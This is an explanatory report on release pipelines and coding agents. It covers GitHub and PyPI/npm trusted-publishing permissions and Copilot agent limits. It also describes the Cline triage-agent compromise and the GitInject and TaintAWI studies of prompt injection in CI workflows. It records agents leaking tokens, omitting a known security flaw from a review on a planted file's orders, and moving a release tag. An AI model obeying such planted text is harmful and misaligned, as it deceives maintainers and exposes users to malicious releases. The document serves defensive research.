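The larger change is in who can publish. Anyone who held Pocketdate's old upload token could publish, whereas now anyone whose GitHub permissions let them start release.yml or alter what it does can. PyPI advises maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens", and to let a person or program start the workflow only if they would also trust it with such a token. Ines and Rafal would never have pasted their PyPI token into the agent's instructions, but they have given the agent much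 the same power by giving it the Write role.

The registries do restrict who can change trusted publisher settings. npm requires a maintainer to use a second factor to register or change a trusted publisher, and since July 2026 GitHub has blocked tokens that bypass the second factor from changing those settings. Pocketdate's agent has no PyPI account, so it couldn't register a new workflow, but it doesn't need to because it can use the existing one.

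Maintainers can overlook old registrations too. PyPI attaches a trusted publisher to the project, not to the person who added it. If Rafal left Pocketdate and Ines removed him from the project on PyPI, any publisher he had registered would still work. PyPI recommends reviewing all of a project's trusted publishers whenever a maintainer leaves.

However, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, rates publishing by hand from a maintainer's own computer, with a strong second factor, as the most secure option for many projects. It favours this method for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, because the publisher's identity is clear and a pipeline has more parts that can go wrong. Larger teams may find it slow, and each maintainer has to protect their own credentials. This argument fits Pocketdate fairly well, since it has two maintainers and thousands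 of dependent projects. But if Ines published by hand, users would again have to trust her laptop, and someone would have to be available to make each release.

### Events that can start a release

The workflow's file lists the events that start it. Pocketdate's release workflow runs when someone pushes a version tag, as does the example in npm's guide, but projects choose other events too. GitHub's documentation on events and roles shows who can cause each one:

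| Event | Who can cause it on GitHub | Could Pocketdate's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | Anyone with the Write role, subject to the rules on protected branches | Yes, but on the main branch only after an approving review |
| Push of a tag | Anyone with the Write role, unless a rule protects the tag | Yes |
| Publication of a release on GitHub | Anyone with the Write role | Yes |
| Manual start | Anyone with the Write role, if the workflow allows it | Yes, if the workflow allows it |
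| Schedule | GitHub, at set times, using the latest commit on the main branch | Not directly, but its merged changes would be included |

Some projects publish after every merge into the main branch. The branch's protection then also covers the release, so at Pocketdate a person would have approved the change. But a single bad commit on that branch can go straight to users. Raj (2026) reports that in August 2026, malicious versions of keyv, a widely used JavaScript storage library, went out through the project's own pipeline after a commit to its main branch.

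A scheduled release needs no push when it publishes, so the maintainers may get no alert. A change that Rafal approved on Friday afternoon could reach users on Sunday night, when neither he nor Ines is watching. A release on GitHub is a page with notes and files for one version. If a project's workflow responds to new releases, publishing that page sends the package to the registry, even though it may feel like paperwork.

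A manual start is also one of the exceptions to GitHub's rule that a workflow job's own token cannot trigger another workflow. A project that relies on this rule to keep its agent from publishing should check whether the release workflow allows a manual start.

The publishing workflow file is part of the repository, and PyPI's security page warns that by default anyone who can commit freely to the repository can change the workflow to run on events the maintainers never intended. The page advises care when adding contributors and administrators. It doesn't mention agents, but the same caution applies to any account with the Write role.

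Outsiders face more obstacles. A pull request from a fork normally cannot obtain an identity token for the original repository, even if it starts the workflow that requests one. PyPI's page describes an exception, the pull_request_target event, which runs a workflow with the original repository's privileges in response to an outsider's pull request. npm refuses identity tokens from that event, and in October 2026 it began refusing them from workflows that start when someone comments on an issue or pull request. Any GitHub user can usually leave such a comment on a public repository. Since 2 December, GitHub has blocked pull_request_target by default in all public repositories.

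Since June 2026, according to GitHub, administrators have also been able to set a policy for a repository or a whole organisation on which accounts and which kinds of event may start workflows. Someone who can only edit the repository's contents can change the list of events in the workflow's file, but not this policy.

### Reviewers, tag rules and small upload jobs

The environment field on PyPI's form, which Ines left empty, is the main defence against a contributor who edits the workflow. If a job uses an environment with required reviewers, GitHub pauses the job until one of them approves it. Only administrators can change an environment's rules, so Pocketdate's agent could not remove Rafal from the reviewers. The maintainers of pip-audit, a tool that checks Python projects for known vulnerabilities, use such an environment and allow only their maintenance and admin teams to approve a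 release.

Besides setting up the environment on GitHub, Ines would have to enter its name at PyPI. Otherwise PyPI would accept an upload from release.yml whether or not the job had used the environment, and somebody with the Write role could bypass the environment by deleting the reference to it. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, a developer's blog post, observes that many npm configurations leave the equivalent field blank. An environment can also restrict which branches and tags may use it, which makes up for the lack of a branch field on the registries' forms.

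PyPI called the environment "strongly recommended" when it launched trusted publishing, but has never required it. A maintainer who wants the simplest setup can leave it out, as Ines did, and the first release will still work.

Tag rules are a second safeguard. PyPI suggests that projects that publish from tags let only people with the Maintain role or higher create or change version tags. Pocketdate's agent has the lower Write role, so this rule would stop it from releasing a version with an ordinary tag push. The rule would not stop the agent from editing the workflow on an unprotected branch so that a different event triggers it, so PyPI recommends an environment with reviewers for that risk.

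PyPI also advises building the package in one job and using a separate job only to fetch the finished files and upload them. Any code that runs in a job with permission to request an identity token, including code from a dependency, might misuse that permission. Splitting the jobs, as Pocketdate does, keeps the build tools and their dependencies out of the job that can request the token. It doesn't help if the build job produces harmful files.

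Since September 2026, npm has allowed a package to have more than one trusted publishing configuration, for instance to separate test versions from stable ones (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). A release needs to match only one configuration, and the configurations never restrict each other. If a project protects its stable releases with an environment but registers a second workflow for test versions without one, an attacker can publish more easily through the second workflow. GitHub recommends allowing each configuration only to stage releases, so that a maintainer has to approve them at the registry.

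For Pocketdate, the easiest improvement would be to create an environment with Ines and Rafal as reviewers and enter its name at PyPI. This would bring back the extra click they found a nuisance. The protection would depend on which credential the agent uses. GitHub identifies reviewers by account, so if Rafal had given the agent a personal token with enough permissions, the agent could approve the release in his name.

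## What coding agents are allowed to do in a repository

What an agent can do in a repository depends mostly on the credential it holds. Some agents run on a company's servers under their own identity. Others run inside a CI workflow and use that job's token, or run on a developer's computer and use the developer's login. If Pocketdate's agent used Rafal's personal token, GitHub would give it Rafal's rights and treat everything it did as Rafal's work.

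### Whose rights the agent has

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has its own identity. When a developer gives it a task, it works on a temporary machine with permissions that GitHub chose, which are narrower than the developer's. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, Copilot is the author of each commit and the person who started the task is the co-author. GitHub signs the commits, and each commit message links to the session log. Since June 2026, GitHub's generated release notes have credited both Copilot and the developer who asked for the change (GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026)).

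For companies on GitHub's enterprise plan, the audit log shows whether an agent acted, in which session and for which user, according to GitHub's guide to governing agents. The log covers events such as commits, pull requests and policy changes. To find out which commands the agent ran and why, an administrator has to read the session's transcript on GitHub's website, which offers no way to export it.

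An agent running in a workflow usually has the permissions of the job's token. The workflow file sets those permissions, so one job might only be able to read the repository while the next can write to it. An organisation can choose a default, but GitHub tells enterprise owners that developers can set their own permissions in these files, and it recommends granting the minimum each workflow needs. GitHub attributes a push made with this token to a bot account that all workflows share. The commit history therefore shows only that a workflow pushed the commit, so a maintainer has to open the record of that run to find out that an agent wrote it.

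Knowing where an agent runs is not enough to know what it can change. Copilot cloud agent can also run on the machines that GitHub uses for workflows, but it gets a separate token there, which an organisation's policy on job tokens doesn't affect. Only the setup steps that prepare Copilot's machine use the job's token.

An agent on a developer's computer can do whatever the developer's login allows. Ines and Rafal are administrators, so an agent using either login could remove the protection from Pocketdate's main branch, which the project's own agent cannot do. GitHub would log the change under that person's name. Some agents list themselves as co-author in the commit message, but anyone can leave that line out because the message is ordinary text.

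By default, Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, can reach only the folder where the developer started it, and it asks before it changes a file or runs a command that may be dangerous. The overview in GitHub's card for the tool says that all of its actions require explicit permission, but the card also lists options that grant every permission at once and says that people who let the tool work unattended will typically use them. The prompts control only what happens on the developer's computer. Once the developer has allowed a push, GitHub applies the developer's rights to it.

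### What Copilot cloud agent can do by default

Only people with write access to a repository can assign work there to Copilot cloud agent. The agent is on by default for individual subscribers, but off for organisations on GitHub's Business and Enterprise plans until an administrator enables it. In either case, a repository's owner can block the agent from working in that repository.

If Pocketdate used Copilot, the stranger who reported the leap-year bug could write the issue but could not assign it to the agent. Rafal could, and the stranger's words would then become part of the agent's prompt. GitHub filters out hidden characters, which someone could use to hide instructions from Rafal in an issue. The filter doesn't remove visible instructions, so Rafal still has to read the issue before assigning it.

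Copilot can push to only one branch. For a new task, this is a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/", and if someone calls the agent from an existing pull request, it is that pull request's branch. Copilot cannot push to the main branch or access another repository. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, adds in *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* that the agent's credentials allow simple pushes but not direct use of Git's push command. Because a tag is not a branch, these limits should also keep Copilot from pushing a version tag, which would start Pocketdate's release.

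Copilot cannot merge pull requests. Like human developers, it has to follow a repository's rulesets, which are the rules that administrators set for branches and tags. Where a project requires reviews, the person who asked Copilot for a change may approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* marks this restriction as important.

This last restriction would have changed how the leap-year fix reached users. Rafal assigned the issue to Pocketdate's agent, approved the result and merged it, so one person made every decision. If the agent had been Copilot, GitHub would have held the fix until Ines approved it too. That would have taken some time, but Pocketdate's rule would have ensured that a second person looked at the fix, which is generally the purpose of review rules.

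GitHub also treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows don't run on its changes until someone with write access clicks a button to approve them. Rafal could click it even for a change he had requested himself. Copilot cannot read the secrets that a project stores for its workflows. Administrators keep a separate set for Copilot, so a maintainer has to decide to share each secret with it.

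A firewall limits which websites the agent can contact. The standard list of permitted sites includes package registries, because the agent often has to install dependencies to test its work. GitHub also scans new code for known kinds of vulnerability, for passwords left in files and for dependencies with published flaws. According to GitHub's configuration instructions, repository administrators can turn off some of these checks to make the agent faster.

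### Running workflows without approval

By default, Copilot's work sits untested until someone notices it and approves the GitHub Actions workflows that test it. In March 2026, GitHub gave repository administrators a setting to skip this approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, which uses the agent's earlier name, says that some teams may want faster feedback "despite the risks".

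On the settings page, GitHub warns that, without approval, unreviewed code written by Copilot could get permission to change the repository or could access the project's secrets. This can happen because testing a change means running it. If the job that runs the tests has a token that can write to the repository, the code being tested may be able to use that token. Copilot's own narrow permissions don't prevent this, because the code runs with the workflow's permissions.

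If approval is off, workflows can run before anyone has read the change. Requiring approval gives a maintainer a chance to read it first, and GitHub asks maintainers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files, which could alter what the job does or can access.

A project whose tests run with a read-only token and no secrets risks little by turning approval off, and gets its test results sooner. The risk is greater for a project that publishes from a workflow. GitHub tells enterprise owners that repository administrators will be able to turn approval off, and suggests agreeing with them on the preferred setting in advance.

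### When an AI's approval counts as a review

On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting a second Copilot product, Copilot code review, approve pull requests. This product reads a proposed change and comments on it, and every review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) states that this assessment alone does not count towards the requirements for merging.

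An actual approval from Copilot counts only if an administrator has switched the feature on. An enterprise can forbid it everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, and an organisation can leave it to each repository. Repository administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain files, so Ines could let it approve only documentation changes. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's, and somebody has to ask for a new review. The feature is still in public preview.

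Changes to Pocketdate's main branch need one approving review. If Ines enabled Copilot's approvals for all files, Copilot could supply that review. The project's agent, whose Write role allows merging, could then merge its own change into the main branch without either maintainer having read it. If Pocketdate required two approvals, a reviewer other than Copilot would still have to give one of them.

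Copilot cloud agent would leave a person slightly more involved, since it cannot merge. But GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote, so a project could have one Copilot product write a change and another approve it, leaving a person only to press the merge button. This is in tension with GitHub's own application card, which advises developers to use Copilot code review "to supplement human reviews, not to replace them" and acknowledges that it can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes.

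Besides requiring a number of approvals, projects can list who is responsible for which parts of the repository in a file named CODEOWNERS, and require one of those people to approve any change there. The documentation for Extra CODEOWNERS, a tool that extends this feature, distinguishes between having enough approvals overall and having the right owner's approval for each part. If Ines named herself and Rafal as owners of the workflow files, an approval from Copilot would count towards the required number but wouldn't replace an owner's approval. The documentation also notes that GitHub doesn't promise to count reviews by other companies' apps towards the required number.

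Pocketdate's agent doesn't need this feature, because its Write role already lets it approve any pull request except its own.

### Agents that start without being asked

Copilot cloud agent normally starts only when someone gives it a task. Since June 2026, users have also been able to set up automations, which start it on a schedule or when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening an issue (GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026)). In August, GitHub (2026) added comments as a trigger. The user writes the prompt once and chooses which tools the agent may use, such as tools for pushing changes or only for labeling issues.

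GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says that automations are available only in private and internal repositories, so Pocketdate, which is public, can't have one. By default, an automation also ignores events from people without write access, to guard against prompt injection. An administrator can disable this protection in the repository's settings. An issue from any author could then start the agent before a maintainer had read it.

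GitHub attributes an automation's pushes and pull requests to the automation's creator, who cannot approve those pull requests. Anyone with write access can create an automation, but not even the repository's administrators can see another person's automation in the list. Administrators can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt and the log. To find out which automations might start an agent in the future, they therefore have to ask colleagues or infer them from earlier sessions.

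### Instructions and permissions

Developers can also assign work on GitHub to other companies' agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub's governance guide recommends that enterprises leave these agents off until someone has reviewed them. It also recommends the same tests, security scans and reviews for an agent's code as for a person's.

Many projects try to control their agents with written instructions kept in files in the repository. One of the guide's examples tells agents not to change workflow files without explicit approval, but nothing on GitHub enforces this instruction. Some agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, while others look for CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md, so an agent might break a project's rule because it never opened the file containing it. The guide also warns that the same repository can produce different behaviour depending on where the agent runs.

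The instruction files need protection as well. Anyone who edits them can change how an agent behaves in every later session, so GitHub recommends that a person review any change to them. A ruleset can require this review and, unlike an instruction, applies whether or not the agent has read it.

### What this means for Pocketdate

Like Copilot, Pocketdate's agent has its own account, but Ines and Rafal gave it the ordinary Write role, so none of Copilot's special limits apply to it. The table compares Copilot's limits with what an agent at Pocketdate would need in order to do the same things.

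| Action | Default limit on Copilot cloud agent | What would let an agent do it at Pocketdate |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a branch | It can push only to the one branch for its task | A credential with the Write role, which works on every unprotected branch |
| Merge into the main branch | It cannot merge | A credential with the Write role, once the change has an approving review; Copilot code review can give one if an administrator allows it |
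| Push a version tag | It can push only to a branch | A credential with the Write role, because Pocketdate has no rule for tags |
| Start a workflow | Workflows wait for approval from someone with write access | For Copilot, the setting that skips approval; for other agents, a GitHub App's token or a person's token |
| Edit a workflow file | None on its own branch, but by default a person must approve the workflow run and merge the change | A credential with the Write role; access tokens also need GitHub's separate permission for workflow files |

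Pocketdate's agent can take all of these actions without waiting for somebody else, except merging. Copilot would be safer without any extra work by the maintainers.

### How much of the work agents do

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), found that the share of pull requests first drafted by agents rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September. The September figure covers only that month, and it doesn't measure lines of code or how many of those pull requests were merged. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number of agent-drafted pull requests that month at 110 million, about six times as many as in March, and notes that the report's totals generally include both public and private repositories.

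GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so it treats the figure as a minimum. If an agent used a developer's login and left no sign that it was an agent, its activity would look like the developer's.

Judging by these numbers, agents also did not simply replace human work. If the 110 million agent pull requests were just over 40% of September's total, that total was at most 275 million, up from roughly 110 million in March. Pull requests with no detected agent would then have grown from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, though undetected agents probably account for some of that increase.

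Agents' pull requests may also take longer to check. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports from the same data that 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. The difference is modest, but at this volume it means a lot of extra reading for people like Rafal.

Counts from public repositories, where most open-source packages come from, are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks pull requests carrying an agent's mark on public GitHub, put the share at 21% of its sample at the end of October 2026, down from 32.5% in a late September snapshot. Such a large swing in five weeks suggests that the method is still rough, and the company labels the tracker a preview. AI World found in 2026 that people still wrote more pull requests than agents did in widely used projects. It calculated that agents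 would overtake people within a year if growth continued at the same pace, but said this seemed unrealistic.

*Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of agent use, such as an agent's name among a commit's authors, and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted a coding agent. The estimate dates from early in the agents' spread, and a project could count as an adopter without using an agent for most of its work.

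Copilot cloud agent has detailed defaults but accounts for very little of this public activity. In the week to 25 October, Amplifying counted some 2.1 million pull requests from the six agents it tracks. About 13,000 came from Copilot cloud agent and about 1.6 million from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The marks identify the tool but not the credential, so they don't distinguish agents with a restricted account from those using a developer's own login.

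## Agents in build pipelines that read text from strangers

Rafal decides when Pocketdate's agent reads an issue, but other projects run an agent inside a CI workflow that starts automatically whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. Some of these agents triage issues by reading and labelling each new one, and often write a first reply. Others review proposed code. These agents save time for maintainers who receive more issues and pull requests than they can read.

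These workflows also let strangers influence what the agent does. The workflow passes whatever a stranger writes in an issue to an agent that has a token for the repository and can often run commands. The agent runs inside the project's own pipeline, sometimes close to the jobs that publish releases. If it follows an instruction in the issue, the stranger can use the project's access without a maintainer having to do anything. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's term for this combination, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, text from untrusted people and a way to send information out.

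Workflows usually include such an agent as an action, a ready-made step that the agent's maker publishes. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to the action for Claude Code, 2,200 to the one for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 to the one for Google's Gemini. The counts don't show how many of those projects let outsiders start the agent.

### Cline's triage agent

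Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in their editors or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its makers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue in Cline's repository. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the machine running the workflow. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

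The triage workflow's token let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it ran on the main branch, so it shared a build cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly builds, the test versions released automatically every day. Someone who controlled the triage workflow could tamper with the cached files, which the nightly workflow would then load while it had access to Cline's publishing tokens. GitHub has since limited which runs can write to a shared cache.

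Those tokens worked for ordinary releases as well as nightly ones. On npm, Cline used one package for both, and a token that covers a package covers all its versions. On the two marketplaces where Cline published its editor extension, a token covers everything from the same publisher. Cline's workflow for ordinary releases required a maintainer's approval, but a thief with one of the tokens could publish without using that workflow.

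Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the flaw in late December and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). On 1 January 2026 Khan sent Cline a private report through GitHub and an email to its security address. Khan then contacted a developer on 8 January, the chief executive on 18 January and the security address again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

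Cline then began replacing its publishing tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces, and Khan forwarded the message to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. It had also checked all releases since 21 December, including 41 on npm, and found that it had made all of them itself.

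The statement about the tokens was wrong because someone at Cline had deleted a different npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline says it checked the deletion on npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but did not list the exposed token.

### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, the program for running agents, on the user's machine. The editor extensions were unaffected. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. At 11:30, about eight hours after 2.3.0 appeared, it marked that version as deprecated, which warns people not to use it.

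Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes and that npm recorded about 4,000 downloads of it. That is close to Cline's average of about 4,600 downloads per eight hours, based on the 418,545 downloads that Plate (2026) gives for the preceding month in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. Some downloads will have gone to automated systems, so the number of people affected is unknown.

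Cline's advisory rates the severity as low, and Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, thinks the attack had "more the character of a prank". Likhith was more worried, because OpenClaw normally has wide access to a computer and keeps a service running in the background. But Plate points out that the release only installed OpenClaw and did not start that service. A low rating seems fair for the people who installed 2.3.0, but it is a poor measure of the weakness, because an attacker could have used the same token to deliver any program to the same machines.

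### How the intruder got the token

Cline has confirmed that the triage workflow made the theft possible, that the npm token was exposed and that a third party used it. The evidence for how the third party obtained the token is largely circumstantial.

Khan had tested the prompt injection only on a copy of Cline's repository, but the copy was public. Michael Bargury used an archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from Cline's real repository (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public. The issue's title followed one of Khan's tests. Khan independently noticed odd failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had published earlier.

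A stranger tried the attack on Cline, and somebody probably tampered with its cache. Bargury, who investigated with an AI tool, infers with "high confidence" that the stranger obtained the npm token, and further infers, with the same confidence, that this person published version 2.3.0 nearly three weeks later. He dates the theft to the minute the issue was opened, although the failures Khan noticed began three days later.

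Khan first wrote, in the timeline in *Clinejection*, that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the flaw. In a later statement, quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said without qualification that another actor found the test and used it to obtain the credentials. The Hacker News (2026) also treats the route as fact, but says nobody knows who was behind the release or what they wanted. Bargury believes it was a bug hunter making a demonstration. The harmless payload fits that theory, but the release installed software on thousands of strangers' machines, which would be unusual for someone reporting a bug.

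### Whether Cline already used trusted publishing

Accounts differ on whether Cline adopted trusted publishing, which needs no stored token, before the attack or only because of it. Cline writes in its advisory that its npm publishing "now uses" this method, which suggests that it switched after the attack. But Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used it.

The registry's records, which Plate reproduces, show that the unauthorised release, 2.3.0, was published from Cline's user account, while a nightly build from the same day was published through trusted publishing from GitHub. The number at the end of that build's name looks like a timestamp. If so, the build came 51 minutes after the unauthorised release and seven hours before Cline's corrected one, so Cline had set up trusted publishing before it responded to the intruder. It had probably done so before the attack,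 because StepSecurity flagged 2.3.0 before the nightly build came out, and Likhith lists the departure from trusted publishing among the reasons for flagging it.

Likhith's "all" is harder to accept. Khan had found an npm token among the nightly workflow's secrets, and Cline told Khan on 11 February that its organisation's accounts had published every npm version since December. The records Plate and Likhith present don't include the day Cline switched.

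As far as Plate can tell, Cline had not turned off publishing by token, so trusted publishing did not stop someone who held the old token. It did make the bad release easier to spot, because version 2.3.0 lacked the provenance record that came with the trusted builds. Plate suggests that users check for missing records before installing, but concedes that nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of indirect dependencies.

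### Attacks on real workflows

GitInject, which Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026, tests many such attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, plants the hostile text and triggers the agent. When the workflow finishes, it checks the outcome and deletes the repository. If a successful attack would leave a trace, such as a token in a public comment, an ordinary program looks for it. If success means that a reviewer failed to mention a flaw, a language model judges the review, and the researchers checked each verdict.

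The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of the 23 combinations in which the attack suited the workflow, 15 worked. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rate as highly serious. They ran each combination five times and got the same result every time. With so few runs, they calculate that an attack that failed in all five could still have a success rate as high as 43%.

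The results depended heavily on where the agent found the instruction. Not counting an attack that only runs up the owner's bill, six of the nine models refused every instruction that the researchers placed in the text of an issue or pull request. Seven of the nine followed the instruction when a pull request added it in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where agents look for a project's rules. The workflow fetches the proposed files before the agent starts, so the agent mistakes a stranger's file for the maintainers' own. GitHub's advice to have a person review changes to these files doesn't help here, because the agent reads the file before anyone merges it.

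In one test, a pull request contained a security check with a subtle flaw, along with a file telling the reviewer to leave that kind of code to another team. Claude complied and commented only on other matters. When the researchers left the file out, Claude reported the flaw.

Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the planted files. Each was the newest model tested from its maker, which is encouraging, but the newest Gemini tested obeyed both files it was given. All three companies have since released newer models. Isbarov and colleagues warn maintainers not to assume that the next release will solve the problem, partly because agents keep gaining new kinds of settings file that a stranger might supply.

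The researchers made Google's workflow riskier than its default by triggering it with `pull_request_target`, which GitHub now blocks by default in public repositories. They did this because an outsider's pull request could not otherwise have reached the project's secrets. The theft of Google's API key depended on this option, which Google documents with a security warning. The researchers ran the other GitHub workflows as their makers publish them.

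### Why simulations missed the attacks

Researchers usually test agents for prompt injection in simulations, where a program imitates the tools and returns made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three of these simulators with GitHub's real behaviour on 69 variants of their attacks. Fourteen of the variants actually worked. AgentDojo missed ten of them, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14.

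Most of the misses occurred because GitHub's standard step for fetching code can leave the job's token in a file on the runner, and the simulators had no such file. An agent that followed the hostile instruction found the token only on a real runner, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also recorded eight of the 55 variants that didn't work as successes, because it lacks some of the barriers that a real runner has. The two simulators that reported no successful attacks matched the real results more often than AgentDojo did, since most variants fail anyway. The researchers add that none of the three was designed to imitate a build pipeline.

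The researchers excluded one attack from their results because only someone with push access could have carried it out, but it is relevant to any project that publishes from tags. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate ideas, and one was to hide an instruction in the error message of a failing test, where an agent that repairs failing tests would read it. The agent moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit in all five runs when the change came from the repository owner's account. A change from an outsider's fork never started the workflow, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for. None of the eleven attacks they kept publishes a package.

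### Defences and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues then added defences and repeated the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not leaving the job's token on the runner's disk | 6 | 5 |
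| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Removing Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| All three of the above | 2 | 4 |
| Ignoring pull requests from people outside a trusted list | 0 | 4 |
| All four of the above | 0 | 3 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The researchers recommend that every project, with or without an agent, avoid leaving the token on disk, because this takes one line in the workflow file and has no drawback. Removing Markdown files also removes genuine documentation the agent could use, and it wouldn't catch settings that a tool keeps in another format. The trusted list stops all nine attacks in this set because they all come from outsiders, but excluding outsiders removes much of an open-source project's reason for having an automatic reviewer.

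An agent that can only advise, as in the last row, cannot merge a bad change by itself, which improves security. The researchers still count the attacks as successful because the agent leaks the credential or writes the misleading review.

GitInject covers only workflows that start without a person's permission. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider triggers. Refusing approval would prevent every attack in the study because the agent would never start, but an approved agent is as exposed as before. The researchers therefore treat approval as a different service and don't score it. Their results don't apply to projects whose maintainers read each contribution before letting the agent see it and would recognise a hostile instruction in it.

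### Counting the flaw in public projects

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) measured how common these flaws are, using 13,392 workflows with AI actions from 10,792 repositories. Its program, TaintAWI, follows an outsider's text through a workflow and reports a flaw if the text reaches an agent that can act on it, or if a model's answer to the text controls a later script.

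TaintAWI flagged 519 cases. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of the workflows they had collected. Other people had already reported 153 of these, but the maintainers had not fixed them. The remaining 343 were new.

The researchers gave priority to reporting 187 of the new cases, in repositories that showed some sign of use, but 102 of these had no private channel for security reports. They formally reported the other 85. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed. One of the flaws was in OpenAI's Codex repository, where a stranger's issue could influence an automatic labelling job. The maintainers acknowledged the report.

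Issues were by far the most common entry point, appearing in 86% of the confirmed cases. In 79%, the workflow could change something on GitHub, often a label or a comment. More seriously, in 62% it could run commands or other tools. The figures don't separate out workflows that could affect a release, so 496 is not a count of projects in Cline's position.

Most of the cases didn't involve an agent in the usual sense either. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounts for 393 of them. The danger there comes from the script that uses the answer. Seven of the 26 cases that drew a response were in files named summary.yml, which suggests that many maintainers had copied the same example.

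Comparing the confirmed cases with the number of workflows that use each action gives a rough idea of which ones projects set up safely:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share | Can the action restrict who starts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
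| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

Projects use these actions for different jobs, which may explain part of the gap, but the pattern fits the study's other findings. Among 881 workflows where an outsider's text could have reached something sensitive, a check built into the action protected 335 and a check written by the maintainers protected only 56, with some workflows having both. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions examined offer a built-in check. Cline's triage workflow used the action in the bottom row, with the check set to let everyone in.

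### Known flaws or a new kind of insider

Security researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Khan writes that the components of the Cline attack "are not new", since prompt injection, cache tampering and credential theft were all well documented. The agent made the pipeline easier to get into. Before, an outsider generally had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or find a badly written workflow.

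Chris Hughes, an executive at the security company Zenity, told The Hacker News that the industry should treat agents as "privileged actors that require governance". Wang and colleagues argue that the flaw is a separate class of vulnerability. In a traditional script injection, the attacker's text must be valid code for the program that reads it, whereas an agent may act on instructions written in ordinary language.

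If Khan is right, maintainers should repair the pipeline first. Khan advised Cline to keep caches out of jobs that hold publishing tokens, to publish nightly builds under a separate package with separate tokens, and to give the triage agent fewer tools. Keeping caches out of those jobs would have closed the presumed route even if Claude had followed every instruction from strangers. Bargury's reconstruction also supports this view. Shortly before the suspect account turned to Cline, it had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic with commands hidden in a branch name, an old technique that doesn't need an agent.

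Wang and colleagues configured two established workflow scanners, ARGUS and CodeQL, to recognize where text enters an agent's prompt, but the scanners still found only 66 and 76 of the 496 cases. Neither tracks a model's output into later steps. The comparison favors TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own reports, but it shows that maintainers can't rely on their existing scanners to find this flaw.

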